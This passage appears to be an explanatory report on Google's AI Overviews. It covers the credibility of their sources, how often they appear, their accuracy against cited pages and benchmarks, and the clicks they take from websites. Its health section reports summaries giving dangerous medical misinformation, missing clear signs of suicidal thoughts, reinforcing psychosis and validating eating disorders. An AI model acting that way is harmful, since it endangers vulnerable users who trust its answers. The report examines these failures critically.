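(The middle column varies because each row includes only searches with scored links on both sides.)

The top result was slightly more credible than the sources in the summary, and so were the top three on average. The summary's sources were more credible only when the comparison included lower-ranked links, and the difference was small unless it included the whole page.

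Which row to use depends on what a person would have read without the summary. Someone who normally opens one of the first few results gets sources from an AI Overview that are about as good, or very slightly worse. Someone who picks links at random from the whole page would get better sources from the summary, but hardly anyone searches that way. The figures of 0.732 and 0.611 are accurate, but on their own they suggest a bigger improvement than most readers would see.

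The summaries' lead over the whole page also depends on which websites have scores. Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other measures, each time keeping only the websites that both PC1 and the other measure covered. With ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets, the summaries led by 0.106. With a second set of ratings, they led by 0.013. With a third measure, by Burdisso and colleagues, which estimates reliability from the links between news websites, the first page led by 0.007, a statistically insignificant difference.

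Most of the summaries' lead disappeared when Xu and colleagues looked only at the websites that both PC1 and Burdisso's measure covered. The lead on those websites was only 0.005 even when measured with PC1, so the drop is little evidence that the two measures disagree. A likely reason for the drop is that a list of news websites leaves out social platforms, which fill much of the first page and tend to score badly. If so, AI Overviews score higher mainly because they cite less social media, and there is little sign that they choose better news outlets than ordinary search does.

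### Why did an earlier study find the opposite?

Xu and colleagues report that *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) also used Media Bias/Fact Check but found that the sources in AI Overviews were, on average, less credible than those in traditional search results.

Xu and colleagues point to the difference in measures. With only a few broad categories, a newspaper with rigorous fact-checking and a partisan outlet can end up in the same one, while a continuous score such as PC1 can separate them. This advantage can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues still found the summaries ahead when they, too, used Media Bias/Fact Check ratings.

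The studies also differed in what they searched for, where and when. Aral and colleagues ran a fixed set of benchmark queries across 243 countries and territories and took snapshots at separate times, before AI Overviews reached their present scale. Xu and colleagues ran trending American searches every day for 40 days, soon after Gemini 3 became the default. Google may have improved its selection of sources between the studies, or the summaries may cite better sources on American sport than on the benchmark questions.

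The choice of ordinary results could matter as much as any of this, because the study by Xu and colleagues favours the first page when it includes five links and the summaries when it includes ten. Settling the disagreement would require running both sets of queries at the same time and scoring the same positions on the page with the same ratings. The answer would apply only to the models in use that day, and Google has already changed at least one of them since the spring.

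## How often do AI Overviews appear, and where?

The trigger rate is the share of searches in a sample that produce an AI Overview. Estimates from four American studies range from 14 to 67 percent. They differ mainly because the studies sampled different searches, but also because Google was showing more AI Overviews over time.

### Four American measurements

The lowest rate is the 13.7 percent that Xu and colleagues found among trending searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found summaries on about 18 percent of the searches in a month of browsing by 900 American adults on a Pew Research Center panel. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recorded 70,132 searches by volunteers using Chrome on desktop computers, and about 42 percent triggered a summary. The highest rate, 67 percent, comes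 from a fixed set of 11,372 queries that Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) sent to Google for *The Rise of AI Search*.

| Searches sampled | Date | Trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trending searches | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Searches by a panel of adults | March 2025 | about 18% |
| Searches by desktop volunteers | January–February 2026 | about 42% |
| Fixed set, mostly questions | August–September 2025 | 67% |

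The gap between the top and bottom of the table is the easiest to explain. Aral and colleagues took almost nine in ten of their queries from three research collections made up largely of questions, and they classed two-thirds of the whole set as questions. Only 7.6 percent of the trending searches began with a question word. Google showed a summary for 64.7 percent of those questions and for 9.5 percent of everything else. If two-thirds of the trending searches had been questions, and the two rates had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been

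0.665 × 64.7 + 0.335 × 9.5 ≈ 46 percent.

The share of questions therefore accounts for roughly 60 percent of the gap between 13.7 and 67. This figure is approximate because Xu and colleagues identified questions by their first word, while Aral and colleagues used a language model to label them.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from searches that were not questions. Two-word searches made up 41 percent of the trending sample, and only 3.4 percent of them produced a summary. Many were presumably the names of athletes, teams and celebrities, since half the sample was about sport. Repeated queries also lowered the overall rate a little, which rose to 16 percent when Xu and colleagues counted each query once.

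Agarwal and Sen suggest that their rate was lower than 67 percent because they recorded whatever people typed, while Aral and colleagues used a curated set of queries. That is very likely right. People often use Google just to reach a particular website, and such queries produced a summary only 15 percent of the time in 2025 in the seven countries that Aral and colleagues searched in both years.

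The difference between 18 and 42 percent is harder to explain, because both figures come from ordinary people's searches. Timing explains part of it. Aral and colleagues ran identical queries in autumn 2024 and late summer 2025, and the American rate rose from 42 to 67 percent. But the same proportional rise would take the Pew figure from 18 to only 29 percent.

Differences between the participants may explain some of the remaining difference in results. Pew chose its panel to represent American adults, while Agarwal and Sen recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and accepted only regular users of Google on a desktop. These users may ask Google more questions than average. The Pew team also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some pages may have differed from what the panel saw.

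Of the four estimates, 42 percent is the best for American searches in early 2026. It is the only recent one based on what people actually typed, though it leaves out phones.

### Newer measurements from lists of keywords

Companies that sell search-tracking software measure how often AI Overviews appear by checking long lists of keywords. *AI Overviews just launched in France* (Deda, 2026) reports that one such company, SE Ranking, checked 100,000 French keywords on 7 and 8 August 2026, about two weeks after the French launch. SE Ranking found AI Overviews on 52.6 percent of them, and gives current rates of about 53 percent for Germany and 56 percent for Spain.

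A keyword list counts each keyword once, however many people type it, so it is not a sample of searches. In France, keywords with no more than ten searches a month had a trigger rate of 64.6 percent, compared with 31.7 percent for those with more than 1,000. Weighting keywords by how often people search for them would therefore lower the overall figure, perhaps by a lot. SE Ranking also chose 5,000 keywords from each of 20 subjects, so relationships, with a rate of 86 percent, counted as much as food and drink, with 20 percent.

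Another company, SISTRIX, found AI Overviews for only about 20 percent of more than 100 million German keywords, according to PPC Land. SISTRIX published its analysis in March 2026, five months before SE Ranking reported 53 percent for Germany. Growth could explain some of the difference, but the choice of keywords probably matters more.

A researcher can get almost any rate by choosing suitable queries. At the extreme, *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that Google showed summaries for 97.0 percent of the English queries tested and 97.6 percent of the Chinese ones.

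### Wording and length

The trending questions that asked for an explanation triggered summaries most often. The rate was 84.3 percent for questions beginning with "how" and 73.4 percent for "why", compared with 47.9 percent for "who" and 39.8 percent for "did". A "who" question often has a one-line answer, which leaves less for a summary to add.

Longer searches were also more likely to produce summaries, and 58.1 percent of searches with six or more words did so. Many long searches are questions, but even with questions excluded, the rate at that length was 38.7 percent. Chapekis and colleagues found the same tendencies in the Pew data, where summaries were more common for queries that were longer, opened with a question word, or contained both a noun and a verb.

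The French data suggest that length matters less than the trending searches imply. In the French list, 49.5 percent of one-word searches produced a summary, compared with 41.6 percent of two-word searches and 71.3 percent of nine-word searches. The rate for two-word searches was about twelve times the rate for two-word American trending searches, a difference that length can hardly explain. Google can treat a short phrase like "lawn weeds" as an abbreviated question, while a footballer's name on match day gives it much less to explain.

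### Topic, and what Google holds back

AI Overviews appeared most often in trending searches about hobbies and leisure, at 46.1 percent, and least often in those about beauty and fashion, at 3.5 percent, or only 5 of 142 searches. The rate was 39.9 percent for science, 26.6 percent for health and 7.5 percent for politics.

Xu and colleagues see the low rate for politics as consistent with Google's stated caution on sensitive topics. That may be right, but the rates for sport (9.8 percent) and travel (8.7 percent) were also low, and neither topic is especially sensitive. The rate for politics may instead be low because trending political searches contain a lot of names and breaking news. A fairer test would compare political and non-political questions worded the same way, such as "how does a filibuster work" and "how does a penalty shoot-out work".

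The evidence that Google restricted summaries by topic is better for Covid. Aral and colleagues found that only 1 percent of Covid queries produced a summary in 2024, compared with 51 percent of other health queries. In 2025, 66 percent of the same Covid queries produced one. Since the queries hadn't changed, the increase must have come from Google or from the web pages available to it. An increase that large strongly suggests that Google had been holding summaries back.

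Aral and colleagues link the change to President Trump's January 2025 executive order on online speech, and write that it came "almost overnight". Their data cannot show this, because they took one set of measurements in autumn 2024 and the next in late summer 2025, and Google could have made the change at any point in between. The Covid category also contained only 74 queries.

The 26.6 percent from trending searches is a poor guide to how often patients see summaries for health queries in general. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, sent Google health queries from 11 countries in May 2026. Summaries appeared for roughly 90 percent of queries about common conditions, and the rate fell as topics became more sensitive, to about 42 percent for traditional Chinese medicine. SE Ranking's French rate for healthcare was 71 percent. The trending sample contained few health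 searches, and Google may have summarised a smaller share of them because trending health topics are often in the news.

### Who sees the summaries?

Two people who search equally often can see very different numbers of summaries. At the trending-search rates, someone who makes 140 searches a month would see about 91 summaries if every search were a question and about 13 if none were.

Xu and colleagues suggest that less experienced searchers may see more summaries, because they tend to write full questions while experienced searchers type a few keywords. This is plausible, but they did not observe any users. If Taylor is right that people are moving towards longer, more conversational searches, exposure will also rise without any change in Google's rules. Aral and colleagues repeated the same queries and showed that Google's own changes raised exposure too.

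People may not see a summary that appears lower on the page, because they may click on one of the first results without scrolling down. In the American desktop data, more than 80 percent of summaries were at the very top of the page. In France the share was 67 percent.

### Is it really more than 200 countries?

Taylor's claim goes back to Budaraju (2025), *AI Overviews are now available in over 200 countries and territories*. Google's own list supports it, though some entries inflate the count. In June 2026, Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* had 236 entries for countries and territories, including Antarctica, two uninhabited islands (Bouvet Island and Heard Island), the Canary Islands, listed separately from Spain, and "Eurozone".

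The coverage is still very wide without the padding. The list included 188 of the 193 United Nations members, all but France, China, Iran, Cuba and North Korea. (Hong Kong and Macao were on the list, but the government blocks Google in mainland China.) The list also had nearly 100 entries for languages, more than twice the 40 that Taylor mentioned in March.

Aral and colleagues tested availability by sending their queries with the location set to each of 243 countries and territories. In 2025 they found summaries in 229 of them, but none in France, Turkey, Iran, China or Cuba. Turkey was on Google's list by the following June, so it was probably added late. Taylor's audience in March had no easy way of knowing whether it was included.

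Availability is also a poor guide to how often people see a summary. Most countries in the test had rates between 55 and 70 percent, but Iceland's rate was 7.4 percent and Somalia's was 8.3 percent, even though both are on Google's list. All the queries were in English, which may have affected the results in some places, but this doesn't explain Iceland's rate well, since the same queries produced plenty of summaries in other countries where English is not the main language. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found a smaller difference between large markets, with summaries appearing less often for searches from Germany than from the United States.

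Aral and colleagues describe an expansion from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025, which makes it look more sudden than it was. In 2024 they searched only from the seven countries where the feature was already public. They were still collecting those results in late October, when Google's *AI Overviews in Search are coming to more places around the world* announced the expansion to more than 100 countries. Many of the 222 "new" countries therefore probably had AI Overviews well before the researchers tested them.

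Several large European countries did not get AI Overviews until March 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands AI Overviews To More EU Regions* (2025) lists the countries added that month as Germany, Belgium, Ireland, Italy, Austria, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Switzerland, which is not in the EU. Belgium got the feature only in English at first, although most Belgians speak Dutch or French.

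AI Overviews took another sixteen months to reach France, the EU's second most populous country. In October 2025 Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, said the company hoped to resolve regulatory uncertainty there, according to the technology site Thurrott. PPC Land points to France's strict rules on paying publishers, but notes that Google has never given a detailed reason. The restriction depended on a person's location, not their account's country, so visitors lost access to the summaries while in France.

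When AI Overviews finally arrived in France, they appeared more often in the first month than they had in neighbouring countries. SE Ranking had found first-month rates of 28 percent in Germany and 33 percent in Spain in 2025, against 52.6 percent in France. Google seems to have launched in France with the more generous rules for showing them that it was by then using elsewhere.

### How many summaries does Google show?

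Multiplying Google's five trillion searches a year by a trigger rate (the share of searches that show an AI Overview) gives a rough number of summaries per year. Dividing that by two billion users and twelve months gives the average number per user per month.

| Trigger rate | Summaries a year | Per user per month |
|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | 0.7 trillion | 29 |
| 18% | 0.9 trillion | 38 |
| 42% | 2.1 trillion | 88 |

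The average user would see about one summary a day at the lowest rate and about three at the highest. The audience figure doesn't show which rate is correct, because it would be nearly the same at any of them. If the audience had already reached 2.4 billion when Taylor spoke, the averages would fall to 24, 31 and 73 summaries a month.

These numbers are only an illustration, because all three rates come from the United States, while the five trillion searches are worldwide. A worldwide rate would have to include France at zero for that period, Iceland at about 7 percent, and searches in dozens of languages that none of the three studies sampled. People in other countries may also ask more or fewer questions, which would change the rate even if Google applied the same rules everywhere.

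Google's total may also cover different searches from the ones these studies measured, since it probably includes Lens and AI Mode. Lens searches can produce AI Overviews, though none of these studies measured how often, and AI Mode questions never produce them. The total is also at least a year older than the 13.7 and 42 percent rates. Aral and colleagues want Google and its competitors to publish the share of searches with AI summaries every quarter, by country and topic. Multiplying that share by the total number of searches would replace most of this guesswork.

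## How accurate are AI Overviews?

An AI Overview can repeat its cited pages faithfully and still be false. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast co-host, published a blog post ranking himself first in a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, he searched for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists, and Google put him at the top of its list and mentioned his win. This example comes from the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from April 2026. Some summaries also make true statements that none of their links support. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether summaries match their sources and whether they are true.

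### Do the summaries match their sources?

Xu and colleagues compared the summaries they had collected from trending American searches in spring 2026 with the pages those summaries cited. They dropped 80 summaries that contained no factual claims and 12 that linked only to social media, which left 7,491.

A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each summary into separate factual claims. One summary about the American football draft became 13 claims, including one for the draft's dates and city and one for each of three channels showing it. The model left out opinions and advice and rewrote each claim to make sense on its own, which produced 98,020 claims. It then compared each claim with the text of every page the summary cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

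| Label | Meaning | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 6,840 | 7.0% |

The first two labels count as support, so the cited pages supported 89.0 percent of claims and failed to support 11.0 percent.

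Some of the unsupported claims were minor. One summary said Artemis II would orbit the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another named a ticket seller for the Coachella music festival, but none of its sources mentioned that seller. Each of these errors counts as one unsupported claim, just as a wrong dose of a medicine would.

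Two people checked the model's work at each stage. In 100 summaries, they judged only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims to be faulty, but they found 273 other facts that the model had missed. So about one fact in six never reached the second stage. They also reviewed 100 of the model's labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. The other two labels were too generous.

The reviewers agreed with the model on all 60 of the claims they saw that it had marked as unsupported, which is reassuring about that group. The evidence is weaker for the supported claims, because the reviewers saw only 20 labeled Clear. That label covers 85 percent of all claims, so a modest error rate there could change the total considerably.

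### How many unsupported claims does a summary contain?

With 98,020 claims in 7,491 summaries, the average summary contained 13.1 claims. Of these,

10,816 ÷ 7,491 ≈ 1.4

were unsupported. If the facts that the model missed were unsupported equally often, the average would be about 1.7. Roughly one summary in three would contain a claim that a cited page contradicts, if no summary had more than one.

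The share of supported claims varied widely between summaries. The cited pages fully supported 41.9 percent of summaries, and the rest averaged about 2.5 unsupported claims each. If every claim had the same independent chance of being unsupported, only about 22 percent of summaries with 13 claims would be fully supported. Differences in length explain some of the gap between these percentages, but unsupported claims also seem to cluster in particular summaries. In 205 summaries the sources supported fewer than half of the claims, and in 64 they supported none.

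### What could make the 11 percent too high or too low?

The researchers' software did not read social media pages, so a claim taken from a YouTube video could look unsupported. Of the claims labelled Incorrect or Omitted, 59.9 percent were in summaries that cited at least one social media page. If the unread pages supported all of those claims, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0 percent to about 5.3 percent.

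This assumption is too generous for the claims labelled Incorrect. If one cited page contradicts a claim and a video supports it, the claim is still unsupported under the study's rules because the sources disagree. Reclassifying only the Omitted claims would lower the share to about 6.7 percent.

Live information distorts the results too. In the climate category, the sources supported only 48.2 percent of claims, mostly because weather forecasts came from live feeds and the cited pages had changed by the time the software read them, often hours or days later. Climate supplied fewer than 2 percent of the summaries, so it probably raises the overall figure by less than one percentage point. School closures and other live information caused the same problem in a few other categories. After Xu and colleagues removed those searches, the sources supported between 86 and 95 percent of claims in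 every category except climate.

The method was also lenient because it credited a summary if any of its cited pages supported a claim, even if the link beside the sentence led to a different page. A reader who wanted to confirm one sentence might therefore have to open several links.

### The test by Oumi and the New York Times

At the newspaper's request, the AI start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews with SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short, known answers that OpenAI compiled to test language models. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and repeated them in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. The summaries were correct 85 percent of the time in the first round and 91 percent in the second.

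OpenAI's GPT-5 graded each summary by comparing it with the known answer. It checked only the fact that the question asked for, so a summary could give the right year for an event, add a false detail about it, and still count as accurate. Oumi's staff checked samples of the automated judgements by hand, but at least one sample contained only 25 summaries.

The mistakes had different causes. Google said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. One of the cited pages, on Wikipedia, gave both years, so better sources might have prevented this error. Better sources could not have prevented the error about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. Asked when he entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's own list of members, which included him, but said there was no record of his induction.

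Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a version that Google had corrected. The wrong answers in SimpleQA therefore cannot overturn the result, although three points would be a third of a 9 percent error rate.

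The second objection is stronger. Many ordinary questions are easier than SimpleQA's, so 91 percent may be too low for them. It may be too high for questions about medical treatment or tenants' rights, where a good answer takes several paragraphs and depends on the person's situation. SimpleQA has no questions of that kind, so its result isn't a general accuracy rate for AI Overviews.

The test is better evidence that the summaries improved. Their error rate on the same kind of question fell from 15 percent in October to 9 percent in February. Searching the web also seems to help a great deal. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28 percent of the time, and the company said AI Overviews was more accurate because it draws on search results.

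### Why did Oumi find so much less support?

Oumi also checked the summaries against their sources and found support for 67 percent of claims, compared with 89 percent in the study by Xu and colleagues. Both tests took place after the upgrade to Gemini 3, Oumi's in February and Xu's in March and April.

Much of the difference probably comes from how much of each page the researchers used. Oumi compared claims only with the linked passages and the page's title and address, while Xu and colleagues used the full text. If a page gives a singer's birthplace in the linked passage and her birth date three paragraphs later, a summary that states both would be fully supported in Xu and colleagues' study but only partially supported in Oumi's. Oumi's figure is therefore closer to what a reader finds in the linked passage, and the 89 percent is closer to what a reader could find by reading the whole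 page. The studies also used different questions and checking models, so the amount of text may not explain the whole gap.

Oumi found that the summaries became more accurate but less well supported between Gemini 2 and Gemini 3. Among summaries with the right answer, the share containing at least one unsupported claim rose from 37 percent to 56 percent. With Gemini 3, 39 percent of all summaries were both correct and fully supported.

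Gemini 3 may rely more on what it learned in training, which would produce true statements without sources. It may also write longer summaries. If each claim has the same chance of being unsupported, a summary with ten claims is more likely to contain an unsupported one than a summary with five. Either way, readers in February were more likely to get the right answer but less likely to be able to confirm everything else in the summary.

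### Smaller tests with human graders

The British consumer organisation Which? tested six AI tools on questions closer to those people ask in daily life. In September 2025, before Gemini 3 reached AI Overviews, it asked them 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. Google produced an AI Overview for 28 of them. Experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included giving clear warnings. AI Overviews scored 70 percent overall, one point behind the winner, Perplexity, and one point ahead of the Gemini app.

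According to one overview, customers could leave any broadband contract without penalty if speeds fell below what the provider had promised. That right depends on a voluntary code that some providers have not signed, so a customer who trusted the summary could be charged for leaving. Google replied that it uses such examples to improve its systems.

In a 2026 test of 15 personal finance questions, Which? gave AI Overviews 61 percent for accuracy and 63 percent overall, third among five tools. These scores measure the quality of the answers, so 61 percent does not mean that 39 percent of them were false. The summary on capital gains tax quoted rates that had not applied since October 2024. Google objected that 15 queries were not a representative sample. That is a fair reason not to treat 61 percent as a general accuracy rate, but the tax rates were still out of date.

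Good results for Google's other AI products do not necessarily apply to AI Overviews. In August 2025, the Washington Post and a group of librarians compared nine AI search tools, and Google's AI Mode came first, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Most Accurate Free AI Revealed*. Jordan News' *5 Tips for Getting Better Answers from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Post advised starting with AI Mode rather than AI Overviews.

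Questions about propaganda and conspiracy theories test accuracy differently, because the web contains pages written to mislead. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but NPR concluded that summaries at the top of search results may call for more caution, depending on the product. Australian researchers were more specific about Google in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Ramsay, 2026). One of their examples is a search for "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that has attracted conspiracy theories.

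### Pregnancy and baby care

Errors about health could do the most harm. The results there include the best so far, though the subject has also drawn the worst headlines. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) studied 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care. They took most of the questions from a public record of Bing searches and sent all 1,508 to Google from New York on 8 and 9 April 2025, long before Gemini 3. AI Overviews appeared for 84 percent of them.

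On 322 results pages, Google showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, which quotes a single website. Three annotators compared the two and found inconsistencies in 32.3 percent of the pairs.

Most of these were less alarming than direct contradictions. In 18.7 percent of the pairs, the answers gave different numbers, such as different ages or durations. In 11.8 percent, they differed in some other way, such as how serious they made a risk sound or what conditions they attached to advice. Only 1.8 percent, or about six pairs, directly contradicted each other. One conflict was about whether pregnant women can eat feta cheese, which can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage.

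The 32.3 percent figure measures disagreement, so it is not an error rate for AI Overviews. When the two answers conflict, the snippet may be the wrong one, or the question may be one on which two doctors might also give different numbers. But a parent who sees both answers has no easy way to tell which to follow. The problem is slightly worse for people who skim, because the inconsistency rose to 40.7 percent when the annotators compared only the text Google highlighted.

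Hu and colleagues also found that 89.4 percent of the AI Overviews did not advise consulting a health professional, compared with 92.8 percent of featured snippets. Some questions hardly need such advice, and there is no agreed standard for which ones do, so these figures do not show how often necessary advice was missing.

The summaries did better than expected at giving consistent answers when the wording of a question changed. Hu and colleagues asked 118 sets of questions in neutral, positive and negative versions, such as whether juice is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants, and found no statistically significant effect on the answers. The result was close enough to the usual threshold (*p* = 0.08) that a small effect remains possible.

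Hu and colleagues also found 157 AI Overviews that Google had included in the code of the results page but hidden from view. About 16 percent of these had little relevance to the question, compared with 1 percent of the visible ones, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. At least in April 2025, then, Google sometimes generated a summary but withheld it, which kept some poor answers from the public.

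### Press investigations and withdrawn summaries

In January 2026 Google removed some AI health summaries after a Guardian investigation. *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reports that the newspaper had found false and misleading information that put people at risk. One summary gave false information about liver function tests, which experts called "dangerous" and "alarming" because of the risk to people with serious liver disease. Google had described its AI Overviews as "helpful" and "reliable". The removals suggest that the summaries were flawed, although they are not an admission by Google.

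Google has also said that AI Overviews will tell people when it is important to seek expert advice. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that the warning does not appear when people first see medical advice, and that Google places it below the summary in smaller, lighter type. Google did not deny either point.

Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews technology for families, tested AI Overviews and AI Mode for their effect on children and gave them its lowest rating. Its review, *Google Search*, reports that both products missed clear signs of suicidal thoughts, reinforced signs of psychosis and validated eating disorders. The institute that carried out the review is partly funded by the makers of products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence.

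### How can health summaries be both well supported and harmful?

Xu and colleagues found that health had the highest rate of support of any category, at 94.8 percent. This result is compatible with the investigations' findings.

The simplest reason is that the 94.8 percent comes from only 74 summaries, all for trending searches. A sample that small could easily miss a dangerous answer about liver tests. The Guardian's cases prove that bad summaries existed, but they can't show how common they were. Google may also have improved its health summaries between the Guardian's investigation in January and the study in March and April.

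Xu and colleagues did not check much of the text that people act on, because they told the model extracting the claims to leave out advice, instructions and recommendations to the reader. They would check a statement that feta can carry listeria, but not "avoid feta during pregnancy", unless the summary attributed that advice to somebody, such as a health agency.

A summary can harm someone by leaving out information, even if its sources support every sentence. NHS Knowledge and Library Services' *Google AI Overviews and AI Mode* describes a test in which 13 volunteers in England's health service compared the two products with trusted medical sources. They found that the information was usually accurate and invented facts were rare, but the summaries often left out when to act, when a treatment was unsafe, or when to refer a patient to someone else. One tester asked what to do about a son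 who had been in contact with someone with meningitis. The summary covered diagnosis and treatment, but not what to do after contact.

Checking answers against their sources would also miss most of the failures that Common Sense Media reported. For example, an accurate paraphrase of a page about fasting might be harmless to most adults but dangerous to a teenager with an eating disorder.

If health summaries contain the usual 13 claims each, a support rate of 94.8 percent still means about two unsupported claims for every three summaries.

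### What does a small error rate mean at this scale?

The New York Times article says that Google provides tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9 percent of that is 51 million. This assumes that every search produces an AI Overview, which is far from true. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a total of up to 225 billion false summaries a year from the same test, which is the result if half of all searches produce a summary. At the American rates of 13.7 and 42 percent, the total would be 62 billion or 189 billion.

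All of these totals apply the error rate from a set of hard trivia questions to everything people ask Google, so none of them is a sound estimate. They also count summaries with errors, and none of these studies measured how many people read the false part and believed it.

A safer estimate starts with the average user, who gets about 29 summaries a month at the lowest of the three American rates. If those resemble the ones Xu and colleagues checked, they contain about ten claims that a cited page contradicts. Many of the contradictions would be as minor as the one about the path of Artemis II, and some would be in the part Google hides behind "Show more".

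Rare but serious errors are harder to measure. Suppose that one summary in a million were dangerous. Google would then show about 700,000 dangerous summaries a year at the lowest trigger rate, yet a random sample of 7,491 would have a 99 percent chance of containing none. Studies of the size published so far could not distinguish such a system from a perfectly safe one, so investigations that look specifically for bad answers are useful even though they can't give an error rate.

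Google can withdraw a bad summary for everyone at once, as it did in January, but somebody has to notice it first. The text also changes often. Xu and colleagues compared summaries of the same trending query from different days and found identical wording in only 0.06 percent of comparisons. Some of those changes reflect fresh news, but the NHS volunteers also got different answers when they repeated a question. If a patient reports a dangerous summary, Google may show the next person something else.

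## Do AI Overviews reduce visits to other websites?

AI Overviews reduce visits to other websites. In the best study so far, people clicked on websites 38 percent less often on searches with a summary than they would have without one. It is harder to say how much traffic websites lose across all searches, and how much of the recent fall in publishers' traffic has other causes.

### Hiding the summaries at random

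Agarwal and Sen ran this randomised experiment in January and February 2026. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. The extension recorded their searches and clicks. A control group of 396 saw Google's normal results. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for all their searches.

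Comparing searches that have summaries with searches that don't would be misleading, because Google tends to show summaries for questions, and people may click less after asking a quick question whether or not they see a summary. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by randomly assigning which people had summaries hidden. The extension still detected when Google was about to show a summary to someone in the hidden-summary group, so they could compare the same kinds of search with and without one.

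| | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Summary due: organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Summary due: zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| No summary due: organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| No summary due: zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

The bottom two rows are a check on the method, because the extension had nothing to remove on those searches. The groups should therefore have behaved alike, and the small differences between them are consistent with chance. Clicks on ads hardly changed, and the groups made about the same number of searches.

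The experiment counted clicks from anywhere on the page to any outside website, except clicks on ads. That includes links inside the summary, so the fall from 0.61 to 0.38 already accounts for visits from those links. They were few, about 8 percent of all clicks, according to a later article by Agarwal and Sen.

A drop from 0.61 clicks to 0.38 is a fall of 38 percent, but returning to 0.61 would take a rise of about 61 percent, because the starting number is smaller. A website that would get 1,000 clicks without summaries gets about 620 with them, and a 38 percent rise from there would bring it back only to about 860. The reported 33 percent increase in zero-click searches is the rise from 54 to 72 percent, or 18 percentage points.

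The paper is still being revised, but its result has barely changed. According to PPC Land, the June 2026 revision reports 0.37 clicks with a summary and 0.62 without, a fall of 39.8 percent, and a 34.5 percent rise in zero-click searches.

More than 95 percent of the people in the two main groups noticed no change to their results or were unsure, so few can have changed their behaviour to suit the researchers. The main weakness is that the volunteers were all active desktop users. The effect could well be larger on phones, where a summary takes up more of the screen, but nobody has run the same experiment there. Two weeks is also too short to undo habits people had formed over nearly two years of seeing AI Overviews.

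### Which clicks disappear?

The effect came from summaries at the top of the page. When a summary appeared or would have appeared there, people made 0.32 clicks per search with it and 0.60 without it, a reduction of about 47 percent. When its position was lower down, they made 0.68 clicks with it and 0.69 without it.

This doesn't prove that moving the summaries down would restore the lost clicks. Google decides where to put each summary, and it may put them lower on searches where people already know which website they want and would click on it anyway. Separating the two explanations would require moving the same summary up and down the page at random.

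The highest organic results lost the most clicks. With a summary above it, the top result's clicks fell by nearly half, from 0.23 per search to 0.12. The second result's clicks fell from 0.09 to 0.04. Websites further down lost few clicks because they received few to begin with.

The experiment's estimate for the top result falls between two estimates from the search-marketing industry. PPC Land reports that the software company Ahrefs put the loss for top-ranking pages at 34.5 percent in April 2025 and 58 percent in February 2026. Ahrefs did not assign anyone at random, so other changes could have affected its numbers.

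The effect also varied with the kind of search. In the June revision, hiding the summary added 0.26 clicks to the average informational search, where the person wants to learn something. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect for searches aimed at reaching a particular website or buying something, but they had far fewer of these. This suggests that a website explaining how to treat a lawn is more likely to lose visits than one people look up by name.

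Hiding the summaries added about 0.32 clicks per search for people above the median age of 37, and 0.18 for the rest. The effect was also larger among people who were comfortable with AI tools.

### What does this mean across all searches?

A 38 percent fall applies only to searches that produce a summary. In the experiment these were about 42 percent of searches, and on the other 58 percent people made 0.63 clicks each. With summaries, the average over all searches is

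0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.63 ≈ 0.525 clicks.

Without them, it is

0.42 × 0.61 + 0.58 × 0.63 ≈ 0.622 clicks.

AI Overviews therefore removed about 16 percent of all organic clicks in this sample.

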